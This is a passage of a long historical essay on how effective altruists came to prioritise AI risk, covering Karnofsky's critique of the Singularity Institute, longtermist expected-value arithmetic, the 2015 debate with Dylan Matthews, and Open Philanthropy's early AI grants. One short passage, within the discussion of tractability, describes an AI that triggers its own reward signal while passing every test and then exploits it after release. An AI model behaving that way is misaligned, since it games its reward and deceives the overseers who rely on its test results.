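For most of its history GiveWell had kept to its standard criteria, which let it criticise a charity without seeming to attack the staff. But the Singularity Institute was not repeating activities that had worked before, so Karnofsky gave heavy weight to the competence of its people, and he found little to reassure him. Its staff had written a huge amount without clearly answering his main objections. He found no prominent supporter who had endorsed its specific views on the record. People gave him the names of Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but he thought both seemed to disagree with those views.

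Karnofsky most strongly criticized the institute's view of its own reasoning. He enjoyed the Sequences, but thought that writing well about rationality no more proves that someone is rational than writing well about basketball proves that they can play it. As evidence, he wanted to see successful businesses, major prizes or clear inventions. Without such tests, he feared, the staff would blame disagreement on other people's poor reasoning and hire people who already agreed with them. They also seemed to spend more time on blog posts and rationality training than on AI. And in 2009 the institute had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22 per cent of that year's budget of $541,080.

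Muehlhauser conceded much of this. He agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague and said that, to his knowledge, it had not tried very hard to win endorsements. He thought Karnofsky expected too much worldly success from rational people, since psychologists find that rationality predicts success only weakly, but he admitted that he and his colleagues had often overestimated their own rationality. He said the institute had put the blogs and training first because a research team would need several million dollars a year and gifted mathematicians who cared about the problem. The institute had won judgments against two former employees over the theft and recovered several thousand dollars.

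The institute said that many of the improvements had begun before the critique. Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, the director of development, had joined in September 2011. The staff had merged the bank accounts so that several people could check them regularly, and had produced a strategic plan and monthly progress reports. Muehlhauser said that he had solved most management problems by reading expert advice and asking people who had solved them before. When he called the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation and had depended on others to do it.

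The critique's clearest direct effect was on the institute's writing. Muehlhauser had read a draft and told Karnofsky that each of his complaints was either correct or one the institute had not yet answered with a clear written argument. The two long replies gave some of those answers, and Muehlhauser promised papers that would give more. He disagreed that donors should withhold their money, because he thought the institute would be easier to reform than to replace.

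Karnofsky had advised donors who cared about extinction to give to a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could support better organisations later. Muehlhauser objected that the charity managing such a fund might overrule donors, but withdrew the objection after looking into it. Karnofsky called reducing these risks a relatively high-potential cause and put it on the agenda of GiveWell Labs. He later changed his mind about AI as a cause to fund, and was working at Anthropic when Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025.

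## How ranking causes led from global poverty to AI

A donor could use GiveWell's early method to choose among health charities, but not to decide whether health in poor countries was the best cause. Effective altruists wanted to answer that question too, and trying to do so led some of them from global poverty to AI, by steps that each seem reasonable.

### From charities to causes

People start by comparing what charities achieve. *Introduction to Effective Altruism*, Wise and Kaufman's slides for newcomers, puts the cost of training a guide dog at $50,000 and the cost of restoring a person's sight through cataract surgery in Africa at $100. The money for one dog would pay for 500 operations. Anyone who prefers the operations has already accepted Singer's point that a blind person in Africa matters as much as one at home.

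The next step is to compare causes. Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague at the Centre for Effective Altruism called this the other half of effective altruism in *Effective altruism is a big tent*. They asked whether limited money would do more good funding research on HIV drugs, teaching children to read or preventing climate change. An excellent charity working on a small problem may achieve less than an ordinary one working on a huge problem.

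If distance in space makes no moral difference, distance in time may not either. Nick Beckstead borrowed an example from fellow philosopher Derek Parfit in which someone buries broken glass in a forest. In one version, a child steps on it ten years later. In the other, a different child suffers the same injury 110 years later. Many economists discount future harms by a fixed percentage a year. At 5 per cent, the later injury would count for less than a hundredth of the earlier one, which Beckstead found very implausible.

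Forecasts about the distant future are unreliable, so effective altruists compare causes by expected value. Uncertainty can greatly reduce a cause's expected value, but rarely to zero, so they can still consider a speculative cause if enough is at stake.

Finally, effective altruists look for problems that few people work on, because the first people to arrive can usually do the easiest and most valuable work. AI risk did well by this standard. In August 2015, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research grants. A gift of $100,000 would have increased MIRI's budget by about a tenth but barely changed the world's spending on malaria.

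### The formula

Effective altruists combine these considerations in three criteria: importance, tractability and neglectedness. They often write them as ratios that multiply to the good done per extra dollar:

- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

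The percentages cancel when the ratios are multiplied, so the formula is true by definition. It is useful because people can discuss three smaller questions separately, even if they can't estimate the answer directly.

The numbers in the table below are invented and cover spending over one decade. For malaria nets, suppose 5 million lives are at stake and the world already spends $4 billion. For AI, suppose the world spends $100 million and there is a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that kills all 8 billion people, which is an expected loss of 400 million lives. The last column changes only the tractability of AI risk.

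| Invented inputs | Malaria nets | AI risk | AI risk, less tractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved per 1% of the problem solved | 50,000 | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| % of the problem solved per 1% more resources | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| Dollars needed for 1% more resources | 40,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected lives saved per extra dollar | 0.00025 | 0.004 | 0.00004 |
| Cost per expected life saved | $4,000 | $250 | $25,000 |

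In the second column, work on AI risk does sixteen times as much good per dollar as nets, even though AI risk is by far the less tractable problem. The ranking reverses in the last column, where nets do more than six times as much good per dollar, because one input falls from 0.001 per cent to 0.00001 per cent. Nobody has measured anything that would help a donor choose between those two figures.

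If the donor also counts the people in the next ten generations, each as large as the present one, AI risk becomes eleven times as important. Even with the pessimistic estimate of tractability, the cost falls to about $2,300 per life, which again puts AI risk ahead of nets. The ranking can therefore depend more on how much the donor values future people than on what the donor knows about AI.

### Astronomical waste

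Longtermism is the view that affecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. The reasoning is older than the name. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asked what humanity loses by delaying settlement of the rest of the universe. He assumed that the local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars. Advanced technology might draw 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷ operations per second. That would be enough to simulate about 10³⁸ people at once. If each lives for a century, humanity loses about 10²⁹ possible lives for every second of delay.

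For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, Bostrom assumed 10 billion biological humans around each star, which still gives a loss of more than ten trillion lives per second.

Bostrom concluded from these figures that utilitarians should put reducing the risk of extinction ahead of speeding up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people can hasten or delay progress by only years or decades, so a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would eliminate. If the future lasts a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, which is one per cent of that time. Bostrom told utilitarians that they could simplify their rule of maximising expected utility to "Minimize existential risk!"

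Ten years later, Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, his doctoral thesis at Rutgers University, examined what a person must believe for this to work. He named four assumptions about value:

- Period Independence: each period of history adds to the value of the whole, and the amount it adds does not depend on what happens in other periods.
- Additionality: a period in which people live good lives is better than an empty one.
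- Temporal Impartiality: the value of a period does not depend on when it occurs.
- Risk Neutrality: the value of an uncertain prospect equals its expected value.

Beckstead gave humanity at least a 1 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years and, if it did, at least a 1 per cent chance of spreading to other stars and lasting for 100 trillion years. The chance of both is 1 in 10,000, which gives an expected future of 10 billion years, or 100 million centuries. On these figures, lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million is worth about as much as a century of human life.

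Beckstead argued for Period Independence with a story in which a government plans to build a defence against asteroids for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that huge numbers of people once lived wonderful lives in an unreachable part of the universe. The leaders decide that the defence matters less because the universe has already contained so much good. Their reasoning seems absurd, which counts against any theory on which additional lives are worth less because many people have already lived.

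Additionality is easier to doubt. On a strict "person-affecting" view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist have lost nothing. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead acknowledged that the ranking of causes depends heavily on whether it matters that people exist in the future, but he thought the strict view gave implausible answers about extinction. His conclusion hardly changes on a milder view that gives possible people a reasonable fraction of the weight of existing ones, because the future is so much larger than the present.

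Risk Neutrality causes the most trouble. Beckstead needed it because any single project will probably do very little for the long-term future. But the simplest theory that supports his thesis also implies what he called fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finite one. He had no solution, and recommended that people keep using their inconsistent principles "tastefully". He also wrote that he was not very confident in his thesis, but believed most thoughtful people gave it too little credence.

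In *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, an interview on the podcast Bio(un)ethical, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that longtermists overestimate the importance of existential risk, partly because of their assumptions about future populations.

Longtermists need not choose AI as their cause. Beckstead pointed out that curing a child's blindness also benefits everyone whom the child later helps, and that nobody knew how these wider effects compared with those of targeted work against a particular danger. Hutchinson and her colleague made a similar case for reducing poverty, arguing that healthier and better-educated people make their societies richer and more peaceful for generations. To choose AI, a longtermist must also believe that it is one of the main threats to the future and that work done now could reduce that threat. Beckstead thought existential risk was potentially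 the most attractive target, because people can work on it without knowing much about the far future.

Beckstead's own career moved from global poverty to the far future. In *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, Muehlhauser (2013) introduced him as a former director of research at Giving What We Can and summer analyst at GiveWell who had just joined the Future of Humanity Institute. Malaria nets remained the benchmark in the argument. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill used the nets' cost-effectiveness as an approximate upper limit on the good that money can do in the near future.

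### The case from people now alive

AI risk can also be a priority for someone who cares only about people who exist today. In 2003, Bostrom estimated that if everyone died suddenly, about six billion people would each lose an average of 40 years, or 240 billion years of life in total. He put this loss in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease. On this person-affecting view, he wrote, existential risk would be "very important but not completely dominating", and the best cause would depend on detailed calculations about where a person could help most.

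The probability of disaster therefore matters a great deal. A 1 per cent chance that AI kills 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. *Simplify EA pitches to holy shit x-risk*, a later post on the EA Forum, relies on this kind of reasoning. It argues that anyone who accepts a 1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, and a 0.1 per cent chance of a biological one, within the author's lifetime has reason enough to act, and that the usual discussion of future generations is a distraction. The author had recently joined Anthropic.

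This version avoids most of the philosophy, but it counts far fewer lives. Karnofsky's *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented* says preventing extinction would save 8 billion lives if only the living count, 80 billion if the next ten generations are included, and well over 10⁴⁶ on Bostrom's figures. If 10⁴⁶ lives are at stake, almost any estimate of tractability would justify the work, but a donor who counts only 8 billion needs an estimate that is roughly right.

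The longtermist view also affects how fast people should want technology to advance. Bostrom noted that advanced technology might greatly extend the lives of people now living, but only if it arrives before they die. Someone who cares only about those people has to weigh the danger of going too fast against the deaths that a delay would cause. Urban felt the same conflict when he wrote about AI. A longtermist, by contrast, would nearly always choose safety over speed.

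### The conference at Google

By the summer of 2015 both versions were in circulation, and they appeared alongside the movement's older concerns at Effective Altruism Global. The conference was held at Google's Quad Campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August. A panel on AI included Musk, Bostrom, Stuart Russell, Nate Soares and Daniel Dewey, another AI safety researcher. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) quoted a reporter who called the panel the "most hyped event" of the weekend. Bostrom also gave a talk on what is lost when technology is delayed, which EA Global (2015) posted as *Astronomical stakes*.

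The programme also covered poverty. Jacqueline Fuller, who directed $100 million a year of Google's giving, spoke about that work just before the panel. Jeff Kaufman argued for putting global poverty first. According to his *Why Global Poverty?* (2015), he had expected to be on a panel, learned two hours beforehand that he was giving a talk alone, and skipped lunch to write it.

Dylan Matthews, a reporter for the American news site Vox, had written favourably about effective altruism before and agreed with its aims. His article *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) praised GiveWell and the movement's work on factory farming. But he thought a movement that had begun mostly with global poverty was turning to computer science research that might prevent an AI apocalypse. Several people at the conference had told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by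 comparison. He described the movement's members as very white, very male and mostly from the technology industry, and suggested that "the computer science majors have convinced each other" that computer science was the best way to save the world.

### Matthews's calculation

Matthews explained the arithmetic behind the phrase, and Boing Boing (2015), a popular blog, reprinted it. About 108 billion people have lived. If humanity lasts another 50 million years on current trends, the total will be about 3 quadrillion, and everyone born up to 2015 will make up 0.0036 per cent of it. Including space travel and computer emulations of human brains raises Bostrom's estimate to 10⁵⁴ years of life, or 10⁵² lives of a century each.

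Matthews then quoted Bostrom's conclusion that, even if this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as saving a billion lives.

That product is 10²⁰ lives, but the stated inputs give 10³⁰, because one per cent of 10⁵² is 10⁵⁰ and a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10⁻²⁰. Matthews also turned "a hundred billion times as much" into "100 billion more lives", which is far less. Neither error affects the conclusion. That is a reason to be suspicious of the method, since a conclusion that stays the same when the calculation is wrong by a factor of ten billion doesn't depend much on evidence.

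Matthews objected that the probabilities were "literally just made up". If 10⁵² lives are at stake and giving $1,000 to MIRI lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by 10⁻¹⁷, the gift saves an expected 10³⁵ people and is brilliant. If it lowers the chance by about 10⁻⁶⁵ instead, it saves an expected 10⁻¹³ of a person and is nearly worthless. Matthews thought the argument required telling these probabilities apart, and he did not believe anyone understood AI well enough to do that.

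Matthews's most memorable example was a wizard who announces that humanity will go extinct unless somebody gives him $10 for a spell. The attendees' reasoning implies that people should pay him. This is Pascal's mugging again, and Matthews thought it was a huge problem for anyone who put extinction ahead of everything else. Readers were still sharing the example years later, as in the blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021).

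### The replies

Effective altruists answered within days. Their most important reply was that Matthews had misunderstood how likely the leading advocates thought a disaster was. Rob Bensinger made this point in MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015), published on 28 August. He wrote that MIRI considered an AI catastrophe highly probable if nobody acted to prevent it, and that its staff would have preferred other work if they had thought the risk very unlikely. He told effective altruists not to donate "just in case", and expected those who disagreed with MIRI about the future of AI to support other causes.

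Part of the confusion came from the panel, where Bostrom had called people's chance of making a difference to AI risk "low". Matthews and others took him to mean that the danger itself was unlikely. Bostrom told Bensinger that he had meant the chance that any particular member of the audience would save the world. He compared AI work to volunteering in a presidential campaign, where one volunteer will almost certainly not decide the outcome.

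In *A response to Matthews on AI risk*, Ryan Carey accused Matthews of confusing uncertainty with a tiny probability. Matthews had asked whether human-level AI is possible, whether intelligence alone would let it dominate people, whether it might be only a tool, and how anyone could define a friendly machine. Carey replied that someone unsure about such questions should assign the answers probabilities closer to 50 per cent than to zero. He also quoted Rob Wiblin, who had argued that nobody dismisses the efforts of campaign volunteers just because the odds are long. Beckstead made the same point to Karnofsky about voters.

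Carey's 50 per cent is too high for the argument as a whole. If five separate claims must all be true and each has an even chance, the conclusion has a probability of about 3 per cent. That is still far higher than 10⁻¹⁷, so his main point still holds.

In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), Scott Alexander responded to the smaller of Matthews's two numbers by describing an event that really would be about that improbable. A researcher is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado lifts him into the air, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. He has also won the lottery for the second week running, and a newspaper reports that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the presidential election. Alexander argued that Matthews could not honestly believe research on AI was that unlikely to help. He thought made-up numbers could be useful, but only if they were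 remotely believable.

Alexander himself put the chance of an election between Trump and Sanders at 1 in 10,000, which now looks too low. The next year Trump won the Republican nomination and Sanders came second in the Democratic race. This suggests that even careful people can be badly wrong about small probabilities, though it doesn't justify 10⁻⁶⁵.

Alexander added that the same arithmetic applies to asteroids, whose chance of hitting the Earth astronomers can estimate fairly well. Someone who rejects the case for working on AI risk because the probabilities are invented can't reject asteroid prevention for the same reason. Matthews himself cared about factory-farmed chickens, a cause that many people find as odd as AI risk. Alexander warned that if effective altruists dropped every cause that put outsiders off, they would have to drop that one too.

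Hutchinson and her colleague were more conciliatory. They said that effective altruists who focused on AI were a minority, that dismissing the suffering of the poor was "not defensible", and that Matthews's complaint about self-congratulation had some truth to it. Kaufman discussed whether the movement should distance itself from people worried about AI. In *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015), he imagined an outsider who sees money that could have bought nets going to stop "death-by-evil-robots" and concludes that the movement might as well burn the money.

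### What $1,000 buys

The advocates' reply defeats the comparison with the wizard, at least for people who hold their view. A person who thinks disaster is likely doesn't need to count astronomical numbers of future lives to justify concern, and nobody thinks the wizard is likely to be right. But Matthews got the argument he attacked from people at the conference, and Bostrom had published the figures behind it. Carey conceded it was awkward that people still used it. MIRI's belief that disaster was likely was also a judgement rather than a measurement, and Bensinger gave readers who didn't share it no reason to change their minds about nets.

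Carey answered several of Matthews's other worries less convincingly. Matthews had asked whether research on AI safety might bring dangerous AI closer. Carey replied that the aim was to advance safety faster than raw ability, and that political work and forecasting carried less of that risk, but he didn't show that the aim was being met. He answered the charge that computer scientists had chosen a cause that suited them by saying that advocates couldn't win, since critics would call them ignorant if they were not computer scientists. He also pointed out that Bostrom had started as a philosopher. This is a fair defence of individuals, but it doesn't show that such a uniform group would notice its own mistakes. A commenter on Carey's post observed that Matthews had written mainly about the movement as a whole.

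The hardest part of the objection is Matthews's question about how much a $1,000 donation would lower the risk. A high probability of disaster doesn't answer it, because people can be certain that a disaster such as a hurricane is coming and still have no way to stop it.

Suppose again that nets save a life for $4,000, so that $1,000 saves a quarter of a life. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, giving $1,000 to AI research does better only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 3 in 100 billion. A donor who thinks it lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion should choose AI, and one who thinks it does so by 1 in a trillion should choose nets. Alexander showed that 10⁻⁶⁵ is absurd, but his argument doesn't help anyone choose between these two estimates.

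Bensinger compared gifts to MIRI with monthly savings for a child's education, where the outcome depends on the total rather than on any single payment. Yudkowsky had similarly suggested in 2013 first asking whether a large effort has a serious chance of succeeding, then dividing the credit among the dollars. To take another invented figure, if $1 billion of research would lower the risk by one percentage point, each $1,000 would lower it by 1 in 100 million on average and save 80 lives in expectation. This calculation is more sensible than Matthews's, but the donor still has to guess what the billion would achieve.

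Donors who value future lives as much as present ones can avoid that guess, because with 10⁵⁰ expected lives at stake, reducing the risk by even 10⁻⁴⁰ would save ten billion lives in expectation. But they are then relying on a tiny probability of an enormous benefit, as Matthews said. Alexander defended accepting the mathematics even when its conclusions were uncomfortable, but he gave less than a third of his own donations to charities working on existential risk. He admitted that he could not justify the split and called it "a sanity-preserving exception".

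## How Open Philanthropy came to fund AI risk

While Alexander was deciding where to send his own donations, Open Philanthropy, a funder backed by the fortune of a Facebook co-founder, was choosing between the same causes. Holden Karnofsky, who had told donors in 2012 not to support the Singularity Institute, played a large part in that choice.

### From GiveWell Labs to Open Philanthropy

Dustin Moskovitz became a billionaire by co-founding Facebook and later the software company Asana. According to the encyclopedia article *Open Philanthropy*, he and his wife, Cari Tuna, were inspired by Peter Singer's book *The Life You Can Save*. They became the youngest couple to sign the Giving Pledge, in which very rich people promise to give away most of their money. Tuna left her job as a journalist at the Wall Street Journal, and in 2011 the couple started a foundation, Good Ventures, which partnered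 with GiveWell.

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky recalls that early in 2011 he and his colleagues at GiveWell began to think about ideas that could not meet their usual standard of "proven, cost-effective, scalable". That September they announced GiveWell Labs, a project for such ideas. One of its first tasks was to study the history of philanthropy, starting with 100 claimed successes.

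The partners named their joint work the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. In 2021 the organization wrote that it had "started off as a project of GiveWell". It is now called Coefficient Giving.

Moskovitz and Tuna did not need the same advice as someone with a few hundred dollars to give. Karnofsky said at an event in San Francisco in December 2017 that the couple could spend decades learning about the issues, hire their own staff and create new organisations (Open Philanthropy, 2017). He called the approach he and his colleagues had developed for them "in some ways" the opposite of GiveWell's philosophy.

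### Hits-based giving

Karnofsky explained this approach in "Hits-Based Giving", an essay dated 4 April 2016. He compared two grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 early deaths and the other with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000. Their expected values are the same, so he considered them equally promising. He was willing to support work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail if the possible gain was large enough.

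Karnofsky's reasons were partly historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for farm research that helped start the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving more than a billion lives. Katharine McCormick paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill, apparently with no other funder. Conservative donors spent heavily on changing the American legal profession without any way to predict the result. Open Philanthropy chose these cases for the size of their effects and left open whether all the effects were good. Karnofsky also compared foundations to venture capitalists, who expect a few successes to pay for many failures, and noted that foundations don't have to make a profit.

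Karnofsky would no longer require the strong evidence that GiveWell's readers expected before a grant, because such evidence usually exists only where other people have already spent a lot of money. He also refused to defer to expert opinion or avoid controversy. His staff would approve the basic case for a grant before other staff wrote the public explanation, so that nobody rejected a good idea just because it was hard to explain.

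In an update on its openness, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that, because it did not require a publicly checkable case as GiveWell did, its public writing could not fully explain its decisions and so drew few helpful criticisms. It relied instead on criticism from communities that already knew the subjects well.

Before backing an exciting idea, Karnofsky wanted staff to consider its best and worst plausible results, and to learn the field thoroughly or find someone they trusted who had. His 2011 formula supports this caution, but its bell curve leaves almost no room for anything as valuable as the Green Revolution. The historical cases suggest the value of projects varies much more widely. But people remember successes better than failures, and Karnofsky admitted he did not know how many projects had failed for each success.

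A hits-based funder's performance is also hard to judge. If it makes ten independent grants that each have a 10 per cent chance of success, there is a 35 per cent chance that all ten will fail, even if every decision was sound. Karnofsky expected outsiders to see many of the best grants as overconfident and badly informed. A funder who believes this has less reason to reconsider when outsiders object, and Karnofsky accepted there was a real risk that such a funder would be as overconfident as it looked.

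### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

When Karnofsky first heard about AI risk, in 2007, he accepted that AI might transform society and that a powerful system might not share human values. He doubted the case mainly because few people with relevant expertise endorsed it. He assumed that computer scientists had strong counterarguments but weren't bothering to make them. By 2012 his best guess was that those arguments involved his own distinction between tools and agents.

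Conversations with AI researchers weakened this assumption. Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the danger or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. In January 2014 he and his staff began a formal investigation. GiveWell published notes from conversations that year with the senior researchers Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University.

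Bostrom's *Superintelligence* changed Karnofsky's mind the most. He had skimmed the book before it came out and found its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it, but it won a good deal of praise, and Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", that of giving AI systems goals that match human values. Karnofsky found the critics unconvincing, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. Reports from a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 then persuaded him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

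Progress in machine learning also counted against Karnofsky's 2012 views. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, so this method may make it easier to build an agent than a tool. Karnofsky had also assumed that people could usually inspect a program's reasoning. He now thought this less likely, because deep learning, which uses large neural networks, makes it hard to see how a program reached its answer.

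Karnofsky also came to think better of the people who had introduced him to the subject. He had once suspected them of drawing extraordinary conclusions from thin arguments. When he got to know staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, he found that most of them usually argued that the main scenarios were at least 1 per cent or 10 per cent likely, rather than relying on tiny probabilities. Carl Shulman especially impressed him, because he read his sources as critically as GiveWell did. MIRI had also become better run. When Karnofsky's staff compared causes by their own criteria, they often agreed with effective altruists, for example about factory farming and pandemics.

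Reading about history made Holden Karnofsky less suspicious of plans that nobody can test early. In 2007 he believed that people rarely achieve much by reasoning alone, without trying things and correcting their mistakes. He later read about Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who used simple arguments to defend equal rights for women and the abolition of slavery when such views were unusual. Karnofsky was also impressed by research centres such as Bell Labs, which produced valuable technology with little competition or accountability.

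In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) summed up these changes and wrote that no academic field could claim to be the home of expertise on AI risk. That is a good reason to stop treating experts' silence as an objection, but it isn't evidence that the danger is real, because people who have never studied a question can't confirm either answer.

Karnofsky also decided to give more weight in future to arguments that leading effective altruists took seriously. This would help him notice the next important idea sooner, but would also expose him more to the community's mistakes. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had come to Open Philanthropy from the Future of Humanity Institute, and called his changing social circle a real but relatively minor influence. He thought it "very possible" that his new views were as flawed as his old ones.

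### The case of May 2016

By early 2015 Karnofsky believed the risk was real, but he was unsure whether work on it still needed his funding. Elon Musk had just given $10 million, and the events that had persuaded Karnofsky might have persuaded other donors too. During 2015 he paid Daniel Dewey to survey the field and reconsidered how soon powerful AI might arrive. In May 2016 he announced on the blog of the Open Philanthropy Project, which GiveWell had started, that AI risk would be a major priority that year. At first he committed mainly senior staff time, because he wasn't sure he would find many large grants to make.

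His case concerned "transformative AI". *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined this roughly as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could meet a more detailed version of the definition by doing, unaided, all the work of the scientists who develop a technology that causes such a change, by performing most of the jobs that people held in 2016 at a similar cost, or through an extreme advance in surveillance or weapons. Transformative AI need not be superintelligent, because a system could change the world by being very good at only a few things.

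Karnofsky estimated the chance of transformative AI within 20 years as "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". He meant that he was fairly confident the most thorough investigation possible would put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and highly confident it would be 1 per cent or more.

He had little public evidence for these figures. In the expert survey that Urban and Alexander had used, the most-cited researchers' median answer was a 10 per cent chance by 2024 of machines that could do most human jobs. Karnofsky thought that most respondents had probably answered without much thought. He relied more on long technical conversations with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three young AI researchers whom he described as close friends. He admitted that they were not a representative sample, and readers could not check the conversations because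 nobody had written them down. The 20 years end in 2036, and even then a single outcome could hardly refute a claim of "at least 10 per cent".

He divided the main dangers into misuse and accidents. A dictator or terrorist might use AI to develop an enormously powerful technology, with possibly permanent effects. In an accident, a capable system would pursue a goal its makers had specified badly, or fail to notice that its circumstances had changed. He gave less attention to unemployment because he expected it to develop gradually, and because other people were already working on it.

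Karnofsky was much less worried about accidents than MIRI was. His rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, because he expected people to take precautions. But the risk could still be large enough to justify the work. If transformative AI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years and, to take an invented figure, a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone if it arrives, the combined risk is 0.5 per cent, far above the tiny probabilities Matthews had mocked.

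Karnofsky thought the field was neglected despite the publicity. Companies and universities spent heavily on AI, but only a few organisations worked on its dangers. Most of these had ties to effective altruism, and few of their staff were experienced machine learning researchers. Academics had little career incentive to study such risks. Musk was now putting his time and considerable funding into OpenAI, then a non-profit AI research company, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale.

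### The doubt about tractability

For years, Karnofsky's main doubt was whether anyone could do useful work on AI risk so early. Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and it might look so different from existing programs that all early research would prove irrelevant. He changed his mind because the methods of the time were more likely to matter if transformative AI had a reasonable chance of arriving within 20 years, and because researchers had shown him problems they could already study.

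One example, from Alexander, was a machine that learns to trigger its own reward signal. Karnofsky pointed out that such a system might behave well in every test and find this strategy only after its makers had released it. Researchers can start trying to design programs that pursue the real goal instead of the signal before a superintelligence exists.

Karnofsky also argued that funding could help even if the first projects failed, because it would bring more technically skilled people into the field. This argument makes the case for funding less dependent on any one research plan, but it also makes failure harder to recognise. A funder can count new researchers as progress before any of them has reduced the risk.

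To find opponents, he and his colleagues had asked 35 researchers to talk, and had held 25 conversations by the time he wrote, about three-quarters of them with senior academics or senior staff at companies. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, but most of the researchers had not thought much about the subject, and a few prominent people who were probably very sceptical declined to talk. The conversations are better evidence that researchers would tolerate the work than that they agreed with his reasons for it.

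Karnofsky published his reservations alongside the case. He wrote that his information was limited, and that his closest advisers and other effective altruists might be reinforcing one another's views in an "echo chamber". He also wrote that the AI companies might do all the necessary work without him, that planning for a distant and poorly understood technology might be futile, or that catastrophic accidents might prove easy to prevent.

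He was also afraid of doing harm. Exaggerated media stories had already spread, and he thought more publicity could lead governments to regulate AI too early or turn researchers against the subject. He believed regulation in 2016 would probably be unhelpful, because existing systems posed few risks and did a lot of good.

### The first grants

Open Philanthropy had made its first large AI grant the year before. The table lists its early grants and the reasons it gave for them on its own pages. The dates for the Future of Life Institute and OpenAI grants are the months when Open Philanthropy published its explanations.

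| Date | Recipient | Sum | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 | Pay for good research proposals that Musk's money could not cover |
| August 2016 | Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years | Establish AI safety as an academic field |
| August 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | Support an unusual approach that might prove valuable, despite strong doubts |
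| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 over three years | Gain a role in a leading company's safety and governance work |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 over three years | Increase support after an outstanding researcher praised one result |

The Future of Life Institute used Musk's donation to run a competition for research grants. Nearly 300 teams applied, and 37 projects won funding. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that Musk's contribution to this round was limited to $6 million, so several promising proposals would have gone unfunded without more money. GiveWell's staff were pleased with the result but complained that the institute, which hoped for a grant from them, had led them to expect more very strong proposals than they found.

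Russell's centre was a more conventional choice. Open Philanthropy knew of no equally senior mainstream academic who paid as much attention to the risks as he did. Its staff expected a centre at a major university to make the subject respectable and easier for students to enter. They also forecast a 50 per cent chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of their advisers.

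MIRI was the hardest to judge. Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers and eight outside academics to help review five recent results, nearly all about how a reliable reasoning system would work in theory. Daniel Dewey, who had joined the staff, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers thought the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

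The staff therefore decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000 because they were unsure of their own judgement and because MIRI had described the problem of aligning AI with human values when few others were interested. They also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for their time on the review. MIRI (2016) announced the money as its largest grant to date. Before the review, MIRI had predicted that outsiders would probably not be impressed without much longer discussions, which may be true of difficult new work, but people would expect the same reaction to weak work.

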